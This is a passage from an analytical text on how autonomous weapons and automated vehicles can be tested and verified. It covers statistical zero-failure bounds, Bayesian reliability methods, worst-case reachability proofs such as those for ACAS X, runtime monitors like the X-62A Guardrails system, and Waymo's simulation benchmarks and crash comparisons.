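A simulator's false failures are easier to discover than the real failures it cannot represent. The search lists the false failures, so testers can try to reproduce them, as the SaFUZZ researchers did. It never returns a failure the simulator cannot represent, so testers don't know to try it in the field. Comparing the simulator with ordinary flights reduces the risk of missing real failures for the testers' own weapon but, as with the F-35 simulator, not for the enemy's.

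## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

An automated search can show that a weapon can fail, but not how often. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a single counterexample does not show whether the failure rate is within a required limit. To estimate the rate, testers have to run trials in conditions drawn at random from those in which the weapon will be used, and count the failures.

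### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a weapon fails with the same unknown probability *p* in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at luck that would occur less than 5 percent of the time, which gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

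If a weapon passes all n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A weapon with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A perfect weapon would get the same limit from the same number of trials.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | For comparison |
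|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | |
| 24 | 12% | The underwater drone's trials at Keyport |
| 75 | 3.9% | The F-35's live-weapon events, 2018–2021 |
| 300 | 1% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | |

At the F-35's rate of about 25 live-weapon events a year, 30,000 events would take 1,200 years. Researchers use the same arithmetic to get the very large test mileages they quote for automated cars.

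If one trial fails, testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a 1 percent limit. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser sensors on vehicles, therefore treats 3/*n* as a necessary but not sufficient minimum. The trials must also be independent. A drone's camera that films one truck for a minute may record 1,800 images, but these amount to far fewer than 1,800 independent tests of whether the drone can recognize trucks.

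### Software that almost never fails

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that keeps aircraft in the air and may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

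Repairing each bug as it appears does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how quickly repairs had reduced failures in six experimental programs. By their estimate, testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find just the last bug that had to be repaired to reach the required reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing,

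chance of another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of doing so for another 1,000. Test data from a command and control system also showed diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the ones left for later cause failures less often.

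Few weapons need to be as reliable as an airliner. A drone that misses one target in 20 may still be worth buying, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. But a government might reasonably want attacks on the wrong target to be rarer than one in 10,000, and showing even that takes 30,000 trials without such an attack.

Faster computers have since made it practical to run large numbers of simulated trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but warned that it is then uncertain whether the simulator is accurate and whether each result was judged correctly. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence available.

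### Using what testers already believe

Testers usually know something about a weapon before they test it, such as how its predecessor performed. A Bayesian assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results. A confident prior can replace thousands of tests, but only if the confidence is justified.

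In conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst conclusion compatible with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* how many more tests this caution can require. In their example, an assessor wants to be 99 percent sure that some software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a prior that makes every failure rate equally likely, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, the number rises to 46,861. The finer details of the prior, which the assessor may have chosen for convenience, had therefore reduced the number of tests required by about 42,000.

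A related method drops the assumption that trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which assessors think there is a 5 percent chance that successes come in clusters. As tests without a failure accumulate, the assessors' worst-case confidence that the software fails less than once in 10,000 tasks rises to a peak and then falls toward zero. A very long record without failures starts to look like evidence that the tests were too easy, or that nobody was detecting the failures.

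The fall toward zero is extreme because it assumes the worst case, in which all the tests in a cluster pass or fail together. A system is then as likely to pass a million of them as to pass one. But weapon testers can come close to this case by flying a drone a thousand times against the same target on the same range.

The records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine logs that count a classifier's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Even assessors who tried to interpret these logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. This is another reason to count a weapon's misses separately from its attacks on the wrong target.

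### A mode that nobody has tested

None of this helps much if the trials do not resemble the war. Let *w* be the chance that the enemy uses a mode the testers have never seen, *g* the weapon's failure rate against that mode, and *f* its failure rate against everything else. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − *w*)*f* + *wg*

Suppose *w* is 5 percent and *g* is 20 percent. The untested mode alone contributes 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent.

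| Ordinary trials, all without failure | Upper limit on *f* | Resulting limit on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The first few hundred trials are well worth running. But going from 3,000 trials to 30,000 lowers the overall limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no number of trials can bring it below 1 percent.

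The 5 percent is a judgment. An estimate based on recordings of the enemy's peacetime exercises would be zero. One intelligence officer might say 5 percent after reading about a rival's research budget, and a colleague with the same file might say 1 or 20 percent, which would make the mode's contribution 0.2 or 4 percent. The 20 percent failure rate is also a guess. An assessor who declines to guess it has to allow for the weapon failing every time, which raises the contribution to the full 5 percent.

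The same rule follows from the equations in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016). The paper concerns computers that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. For Sizewell B, a British reactor, testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

Bishop and Povyakalo also show how to prepare for a rare case that testers can identify. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of emergency, which supports an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its failure rate. Only six of the tests cover the rarest kind. If that kind makes up about 10 percent of real emergencies instead of the expected 0.2 percent, the limit rises to 4 percent. Another 300 tests of that kind would have kept the limit to about 0.2 percent. A weapon tester who suspects that an enemy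 has a particular decoy should run a few hundred trials against it before running thousands more against ordinary radars.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method for failures that nobody has identified. The method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Developers can check the limit after every test and stop testing once it is low enough, without invalidating the statistics. In experiments with records of AI coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10 percent.

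This method can help weapon testers only if the test sessions come from the same mix of tasks as later use, or from a mix that differs in a known and limited way. Li and colleagues write that the problem "would be hopeless" if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because earlier trials would provide no information about later ones. An enemy who switches on a reserve mode can change the chance of failure in this way.

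### Is sampling useless for autonomous weapons?

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, argue that statistical sampling will not work for complex autonomous systems (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*). Their reason is that the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". A tester would need to know how often each combination of surroundings, mission and internal state will occur. Nobody knows, for example, how often a drone will see a bus half hidden by a tree while its memory holds a recent sighting of a tank.

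Sparrow and colleagues want engineers to design the software so that testers can see whether an error arose in perceiving the scene, reasoning about it or choosing an action. They point out that the American military already fields explosives without proving their safety by trials alone. The permitted chance of a catastrophic accident is typically below one in a million. Demonstrating that would take about three million trials without such an accident, so engineers rely on analysis.

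Their argument is convincing against any single failure rate meant to cover a whole war. It is weaker against narrower claims, because testers can choose and publish a distribution of test conditions. If a drone passes all 300 trials against a specified decoy, with weather and approach angles drawn at random from stated ranges, then its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1 percent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to reweight existing tests to match a stated model of use. The resulting estimate depends on the model, but reviewers can see the model and dispute it.

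### What faster testing can save

Accelerated testing runs software faster than it would run in service. The time saved depends on how often the software has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if it acted only once a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a one-in-a-billion failure within 16 days. Flight-control software acts ten or more times a second, so there is no idle time to skip. A drone that makes one attack decision per mission is closer to the monthly case, although each trial must also reproduce the sensor readings that lead up to the decision.

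Importance sampling saves trials by making rare conditions common in the test and then correcting for it. Each failure counts in proportion to

weight = share of real missions with these conditions / share of test missions with them

Suppose a drone fails only in dense fog, which occurs on one mission in 1,000, and that it fails on 10 percent of those missions. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. If testers simulate 1,000 missions and put fog in half of them, they will see about 50 failures. They weight each failure by fog's natural frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Testers who sampled missions as they naturally occur would need more than 500,000 runs to get an equally precise estimate.

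This saving depends on knowing that fog occurs on one mission in 1,000, which testers can learn from weather records. They have no such records for an enemy's reserve mode. They could run half their simulations against an imagined mode and measure the drone's failure rate there precisely. But to calculate the overall failure rate, they would have to multiply that result by a guess of how often the enemy will use the mode, and doubling the guess would double the mode's contribution.

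### Many identical weapons

Small failure rates add up across a fleet even when failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure per billion flying hours gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Identical autonomous weapons also share flaws, which Sparrow and colleagues warn could cause simultaneous failures across a force.

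The untested mode shows how much this matters. Suppose a force launches 100 identical drones, with the earlier 5 and 20 percent figures.

| How the drones meet the mode | Average number of failures | Chance of ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own separate 5 percent chance | 1 | Less than one in a million |
| There is a 5 percent chance that all of them meet it | 1 | About 5 percent |

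Both rows have a failure rate of 1 percent per drone. The second is more realistic, because an enemy that has saved a mode for wartime will probably switch it on in many places at once. In that row, the mode causes no failures in 19 cases out of 20, and about 20 drones fail in the remaining case. If these failures are attacks on the wrong target, 20 in one night could widen a war where a single accident might not. Even 20 may be too low, since drones that see similar scenes may all make the same mistake.

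A commander could reduce this risk by sending a few drones first. If the enemy's mode makes each drone fail 20 percent of the time, and the failures are otherwise independent, a first wave of ten would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one failure. This works only if someone can observe the failure before the rest launch and the enemy does not keep the mode switched off until the main wave arrives.

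## Can a proof cover every enemy within stated limits?

To estimate a failure rate, testers need to know how often an enemy will use each tactic. Worst-case verification does not require this information. Engineers set limits on enemy capabilities, such as speed, weapon range, number of drones and reaction time, and then prove that a given property of their own system holds for every enemy behavior within those limits.

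If the only limit is that an enemy drone cannot fly faster than a certain speed, the proof covers every control policy the enemy could load into it, including a wartime reserve mode or next month's software update. An enemy can replace software overnight but needs longer to replace an engine, and engineers can estimate a drone's top speed from a captured airframe. Worst-case verification therefore relies on guesses about the enemy's equipment, which are usually better than guesses about its decisions.

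### Keeping 500 meters away

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle must always stay at least 500 meters from an enemy drone. It needs 2 seconds to react, and from then on it can keep the gap from shrinking any further. Its developers assume that the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks, is at most 300 meters per second. Then

distance at which it must act = 500 + 2 × 300 = 1,100 meters

In 2 seconds the gap shrinks by at most 600 meters, so a vehicle that starts reacting at 1,100 meters never gets closer than 500 meters. This is a complete proof, and it holds whether the drone zigzags, slows down or flies straight in. One rule for safe distances between automated cars works much the same way.

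If the enemy closes at 400 meters per second, the gap shrinks by 800 meters and the vehicle ends up 300 meters from the drone, 200 meters closer than the requirement allows. The proof covered only closing speeds up to 300 meters per second, so it was still correct, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the vehicle detects the drone while the drone is still at least 1,100 meters away, and that no second drone is waiting where the vehicle retreats.

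### Pursuit games

Real vehicles also turn and accelerate, which makes the problem harder. The mathematics comes from pursuit games, in which one player tries to catch another and both can move only within set limits. The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed much of the theory in the 1950s, with warfare in mind.

Reachability analysis works out which starting positions are safe in such a game. A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation, such as both players' positions, headings and speeds. A state is safe if

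our side has a policy that prevents failure against every enemy behavior within the limits

Engineers start with an unsafe set made up of the failures, such as all states in which the two vehicles are less than 500 meters apart, and work backward. They add every state from which the enemy could force the vehicles into this set in the next tenth of a second, whatever our side did. They repeat this until the set stops growing, and every state outside it is safe.

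The answer depends on what each player knows when it moves. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes a common convention in which the opponent can respond instantly to our side's current move but cannot foresee later ones. This gives the opponent a slight advantage, so the analysis is conservative.

The calculation quickly becomes too large as the list of numbers grows. With 100 possible values for each number, five numbers give 10 billion states and ten give 10^20. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, recommend direct calculation for small problems and trained neural networks for large ones. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) applies a neural network to a game described by ten numbers, in which two pursuers chase an evader that can fly twice as fast. Describing 100 drones,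 even on a flat map, would take about 300 numbers. A trained network also only approximates the safe set, so engineers have to check its answer separately before they can call it a proof.

### Two proofs about ACAS X

Some of the most thorough proofs about a real system concern ACAS X, the collision-avoidance software for aircraft. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) defined "safe regions", combinations of positions and speeds in which a pilot who follows a given instruction cannot have a near-collision. They proved that the regions are safe with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of an argument. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who starts to comply within five seconds, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed.

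The proof is about a model, so the researchers also had to compare the model with the ACAS X software, which looks up its instructions in a table. In a longer paper published in 2017, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked 648 billion combinations from the table, which took 480 processor cores about eight days. Depending on how they assumed pilots would behave, between 32 million and 899 million combinations failed the check even when ACAS X could issue a second instruction to correct the first. For each failure, a different first instruction would have been provably safe.

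Not all of these cases were dangerous, because the safe regions leave out some safe situations. But in one case, found with a stricter check that ignored later corrections, ACAS X's instruction to stop climbing would have caused a near-collision. The developers had already found this problem in simulations. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification, because they did not check the values that ACAS X estimates between the entries in its table.

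Most airliners fly straight most of the time, but an enemy will not. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, turned the encounter into a game. The other aircraft can change its vertical speed at any moment, and the pilot receives no warning. They proved that a pilot who starts in a safe region can always avoid a near-collision, as long as the pilot's aircraft is the more maneuverable one. In their most advanced model,

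own maximum vertical acceleration ≥ acceleration the instruction requires + other aircraft's maximum

If the instruction requires a quarter of a g and the other aircraft can manage a quarter of a g, the pilot's aircraft must be able to manage half a g. Cleaveland and colleagues say that nobody could prove such a result against a strictly more maneuverable aircraft. That rules out many of the most important cases for weapons, because designers try to build missiles that can out-turn their targets.

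This proof cannot be valid for both of two rivals, because the condition would require each side's aircraft to be more maneuverable than the other's. One valid proof is enough to prevent a collision, but the side with the less maneuverable aircraft has to rely on the other side's proof.

### Proofs about neural networks

ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones, also used a large table. Researchers compressed the table from an early prototype about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks, and other researchers then proved many properties of these networks. A typical property is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network outputs a command to turn.

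Proving such a property does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the drone responds and what the network commands a second later. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backward from collisions in one-second steps to check whether ordinary encounters could lead to them. They found encounters that ended in collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly and another aircraft that only flew straight.

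Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition, where a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered, and describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem "despite significant efforts". One common task is to prove that no small change to a particular image alters the network's label for it. Such a proof helps against sensor noise, but an enemy who throws a net over a truck changes the image far more than the proof covers.

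Published proofs can also cover a much narrower range than the real system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares the official standards with a set of open-source collision-avoidance networks that researchers use to study certification. In the networks that order turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots.

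### An enemy signs no contract

Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving that a system behaves as required if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Engineers use it to divide up large projects. One supplier might guarantee that a drone's navigation unit is accurate to within 10 meters, and another might prove that its flight software keeps the drone inside a set area if the position is that accurate. The buyer can combine the two results because the first supplier's guarantee is the second supplier's assumption. If the navigation unit is off by 50 meters, its supplier has broken a contract and has good reason to fix it.

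Nobody guarantees that an enemy drone will close at no more than 300 meters per second. An enemy who learned that the proof assumed this limit would gain by building a drone that exceeds it.

Assumptions can fail even when everyone wants to cooperate. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both carried TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. TCAS instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew complied, but the second obeyed an air traffic controller and descended too. Cleaveland and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of TCAS for assuming that two equipped aircraft will always end up with opposite instructions.

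Even when two rival systems both have correct proofs, each can also break the assumption behind the other's proof. Suppose two rival drones approach head-on at the same height. Each developer has proved that its drone will avoid a collision by climbing, provided that the other drone holds its height. Both drones climb at the same rate and collide, because neither holds its height as the other's proof assumed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in their model, which does not allow for another aircraft with its own collision-avoidance system. Civil aircraft can avoid the problem by exchanging messages so that one climbs and the other descends, but rival weapons would normally have no such link.

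### Outputs and joint outcomes

Some properties depend only on what a weapon does. If its software counts shots and stops at four, engineers can prove without a threat model that it never fires a fifth, whatever its sensors report. The price ceiling that would have stopped the two booksellers' price spiral was a property of this kind. A joint outcome, such as the distance between two drones, also depends on what the enemy does, so no developer can guarantee it without assuming limits on the enemy.

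| Property | What it depends on | How an enemy could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires more than four missiles | The weapon's own software and launcher | Only by tampering with them |
| Never fires from outside a set area | Also the weapon's estimate of its position | Faking navigation signals |
| Fires only at military radars | Also its ability to recognize a radar | Setting out decoys |
| Stays 500 meters from an enemy drone | Also the drone's movements | Flying faster than the assumed limit |
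| Never gets into an exchange of fire | Also the enemy's rules for opening fire | Shooting first |

Engineers can prove that the software never fires when its estimated position is outside the area, but not that the estimate is right. Bad inputs can also defeat collision avoidance. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) explains that the collision-avoidance system ACAS X inherits the weaknesses of the tracking signals it relies on, which can be faked. The survey also cites official guidance that ACAS X may briefly mistake its own aircraft for a threat.

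Limits on a weapon's own outputs do not prevent bad outcomes from its interaction with enemy systems. One missile fired from inside the permitted area could start a war, and the enemy's software might misclassify a permitted maneuver as an attack. But these limits cap the damage the weapon can do directly, and they require no knowledge of the enemy, so developers should first prove that the weapon stays within them.

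### Overriding the pilot of an F-16

Engineers can also enforce a limit without proving anything about the complex software that flies a weapon. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor overrides that software when the weapon is about to cross a limit. The monitor needs a fallback, such as turning away from a boundary, and a rule for when to use it.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a test on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA had used for its dogfights. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft could still make a level 180-degree turn without breaking a limit. As the margin shrinks, the system replaces more and more of the pilot's command with its own:

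command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* rises from close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where Guardrails has full control.

Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and out of forbidden airspace in other tests. The aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. The model also ignored wind.

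This is good evidence that a monitor can keep an aircraft inside an area despite a hostile pilot, and the same system could supervise an AI pilot. But the only adversary was the aircraft's own pilot, and the limits depended only on the aircraft's own movements. Avoiding other aircraft is left for future work. F-16s already have a system that automatically pulls them up to avoid hitting the ground, but this is easier than avoiding other aircraft because the ground is stationary.

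### Cheaper proofs

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and describes a method that automatically generates a formula for the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which also uses ACAS X as an example, shows how engineers can rewrite a model and carry its safety proof over to the new version. AI systems can now also write computer-checked proofs.

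None of this makes the limit of 300 meters per second more accurate. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't check whether the assumptions about the enemy are true. Even if an AI could prove the 500-meter property in a second, intelligence officers would still have to supply the speed limit, and they may have seen the enemy's drone only in exercises where the enemy deliberately flew it slowly.

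Cheap proofs do help in other ways. Developers can repeat a proof after every update to their own software. They can also turn the calculation around, and ask how capable an enemy the weapon could handle. If the vehicle in the example detects drones at 1,500 meters, then

highest closing speed it can handle = (1,500 − 500) / 2 = 500 meters per second

Any certificate based on the proof should state that figure instead of calling the vehicle "proved safe". The ACAS X proofs suit such calculations because they use symbols for limits such as maximum acceleration, so engineers can insert new values without redoing the proofs.

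The Department of Defense guidebook warns that formal proof may not suit systems with complex physical interactions, and that assumptions about adversaries in tests may not match real threats.

### Checking the assumptions in use

A weapon can check some of its assumptions while it operates. Suppose the vehicle detects drones at 2,000 meters and measures one closing at 400 meters per second. It has to act at 1,300 meters instead of 1,100, and it has 1.75 seconds to work that out. This calculation takes one line. For harder ones, *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a program that does reachability analysis in real time on a robot's own graphics processor.

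Engineers can also prove that the monitor's code does what they intended. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes such proofs for software that warns when a drone is too close to another aircraft, and for monitors that flew on experimental aircraft. The warning software still needs accurate positions and speeds for both aircraft.

A monitor helps only if the enemy breaks the assumption early enough. A drone could approach at 250 meters per second until it is 1,100 meters away, then speed up to 400 meters per second. The vehicle would start to react by the deadline in its proof but still end up only 300 meters from the drone. Sensors cannot confirm some other assumptions at all, such as that no second drone is hiding behind a hill.

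Developers also have to decide what the weapon does when an assumption fails. If it stops attacking and returns to base, an enemy can drive it off by flying slightly faster than the assumed limit. If it opens fire, an enemy's unexpected burst of speed could start a battle. Asking an operator is better than either when there is time, but a drone closing at 400 meters per second covers 1,100 meters in less than three seconds.

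### The price of caution

Developers could avoid some of these problems by assuming a much more capable enemy, but they would still have to assume some limit on its speed, because otherwise no distance would be safe. If the vehicle in the example allowed for a closing speed of 1,500 meters per second, it would have to act at 3,500 meters instead of 1,100, and would react to drones over about ten times the area. It would spend much of its time avoiding harmless drones, and an enemy could use a few cheap drones to drive it away from where it was needed.

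Cautious assumptions also made safety harder to prove in the ACAS X comparison. When Jeannin and colleagues assumed slower, more erratic pilots, the number of combinations for which they could not prove any instruction safe rose from 11 billion to 14 billion. They note that the worst behavior they allowed for may be unrealistic.

Cautious assumptions about an enemy are most dangerous when they lead a system to shoot sooner. Suppose a ship's gun must destroy any attacker before it comes within 500 meters. If its designers assume a faster missile, the gun has to fire earlier, which leaves less time to check whether the target is a missile. The higher assumed speed makes the ship safer against missiles but more likely to shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Developers should calculate how a higher assumed speed changes both risks before they choose a limit on missile speed.

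## How are automated vehicles tested against road users nobody controls?

Makers of automated vehicles also have to predict the behavior of road users whose control policies they don't have. No company can test its car against every driver in a city or against a competitor's unreleased software, yet driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic. The American company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

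### From recorded traffic to passengers

Engineers start by recording traffic. A test car drives around a city, and software turns its sensor data into the positions, speeds and headings of everything nearby. The engineers can then run a new version of their driving software in a recorded scene and see what it does.

Replaying recorded traffic works until the new software does something the recorded car did not. Suppose the recorded car sped up at a junction and a van followed it through. If the new software brakes instead, the replayed van drives into the car, because a recording cannot react. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that replayed traffic therefore makes people look far too aggressive. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules give way too readily, so a pushy car would do well among them.

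Developers therefore also build simulated road users that react, often by training them on recordings. After simulation, they test the cars on closed tracks, then on public roads, usually with a person ready to take over, and finally on driverless trips in a limited area. Waymo judges each new software release against set criteria and defends its decision in a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Once the cars are in service, American operators must report crashes to the federal road safety agency, including many with only minor damage.

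Even a validated simulator can become unreliable when the car's software changes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a hypothetical simulator that predicts one version's crash rate almost perfectly. The next version, on rare occasions, makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old version never made that move, so the simulator may not model how people respond to it.

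### Scoring simulated drivers

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, is a public contest to build realistic simulated traffic. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a real scene, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The organizers use those 32 versions to estimate how probable the real events were. For example, if a real car slowed to 5 meters per second, an entry scores well for speed if the car slowed similarly in many of its versions, and badly if the car kept going at 15 in all 32.

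Montali and colleagues combine nine such measures, covering how road users move, how they interact and whether they stay on the road. Collisions and road departures count double.

| Simulated traffic | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.155 |
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.287 |
| Best entry | 0.645 |
| Exact copies of the real recordings | 0.722 |

Even exact copies score below 1, because the scoring ignores when in the eight seconds each movement happened. As with simulated radars, movement was easier to reproduce than decisions. The best entry almost matched the copies on how sharply road users change their rate of turn (0.481 against 0.489), but was much further behind on the distance they keep from each other (0.383 against 0.485).

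Other researchers have adopted the score. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, an established simulator that needs far less computing than the learned ones, scored 0.653 on the contest's 2024 edition. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses the score to check whether simulated cars drive like people in cities where they had no human driving to copy. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says researchers need to score whole scenes as well as individual drivers, for example by counting collisions between simulated road users.

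Realistic simulated traffic has to include bad driving, because people do crash and an automated car must cope with distracted drivers. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) instead judges simulated drivers by how many reach their destination without hitting anything or leaving the road, on the assumption that people almost never do either. Several entrants in a 2023 simulation challenge designed their software to avoid or discard simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues, whose recordings already contain few rare events, warn that this removes bad drivers from the traffic and can also hide crashes that the automated car caused.

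A military version of this score would be highest for a perfect imitation of a rival's peacetime exercises, even if the imitation included no wartime reserve modes.

### 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is another use of the zero-failure bound of 3/*n*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. They concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not provide enough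 evidence before the cars went on sale.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much higher standard because they thought the public would accept only cars a thousand times safer than human drivers. Showing that level of safety would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would start again whenever anyone changed the planning software.

At millions of miles a week, Waymo must have passed 275 million miles soon after June 2026. That doesn't meet RAND's condition, which requires that none of those miles include a death. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage still too low for a meaningful comparison. Its total also combines many software releases. It can, however, compare more common outcomes:

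| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from the federal reports, with human drivers' crashes, taken from police records in the same areas. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

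The serious-injury figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85 percent.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although outsiders can download the data and repeat it. The comparison leaves out freeways, covers cities with little snow and does not adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents existing traffic rather than a careful driver. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. These limitations are good reasons not to apply the figures to a snowy highway, but they seem too small to account for an 82 percent difference on the streets where the cars drive.

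The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. In many of those 88, another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind, which the Waymo could have done little to prevent.

An earlier Waymo study supports the same conclusion. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. An enemy will always try to put an autonomous weapon in the responding role.

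None of this shows much about how automated vehicles interact with each other. Waymo notes that crashes involving more than one automated vehicle become more likely as a fleet grows, but its published breakdown has no separate category for them.

### Writing down what other drivers may do

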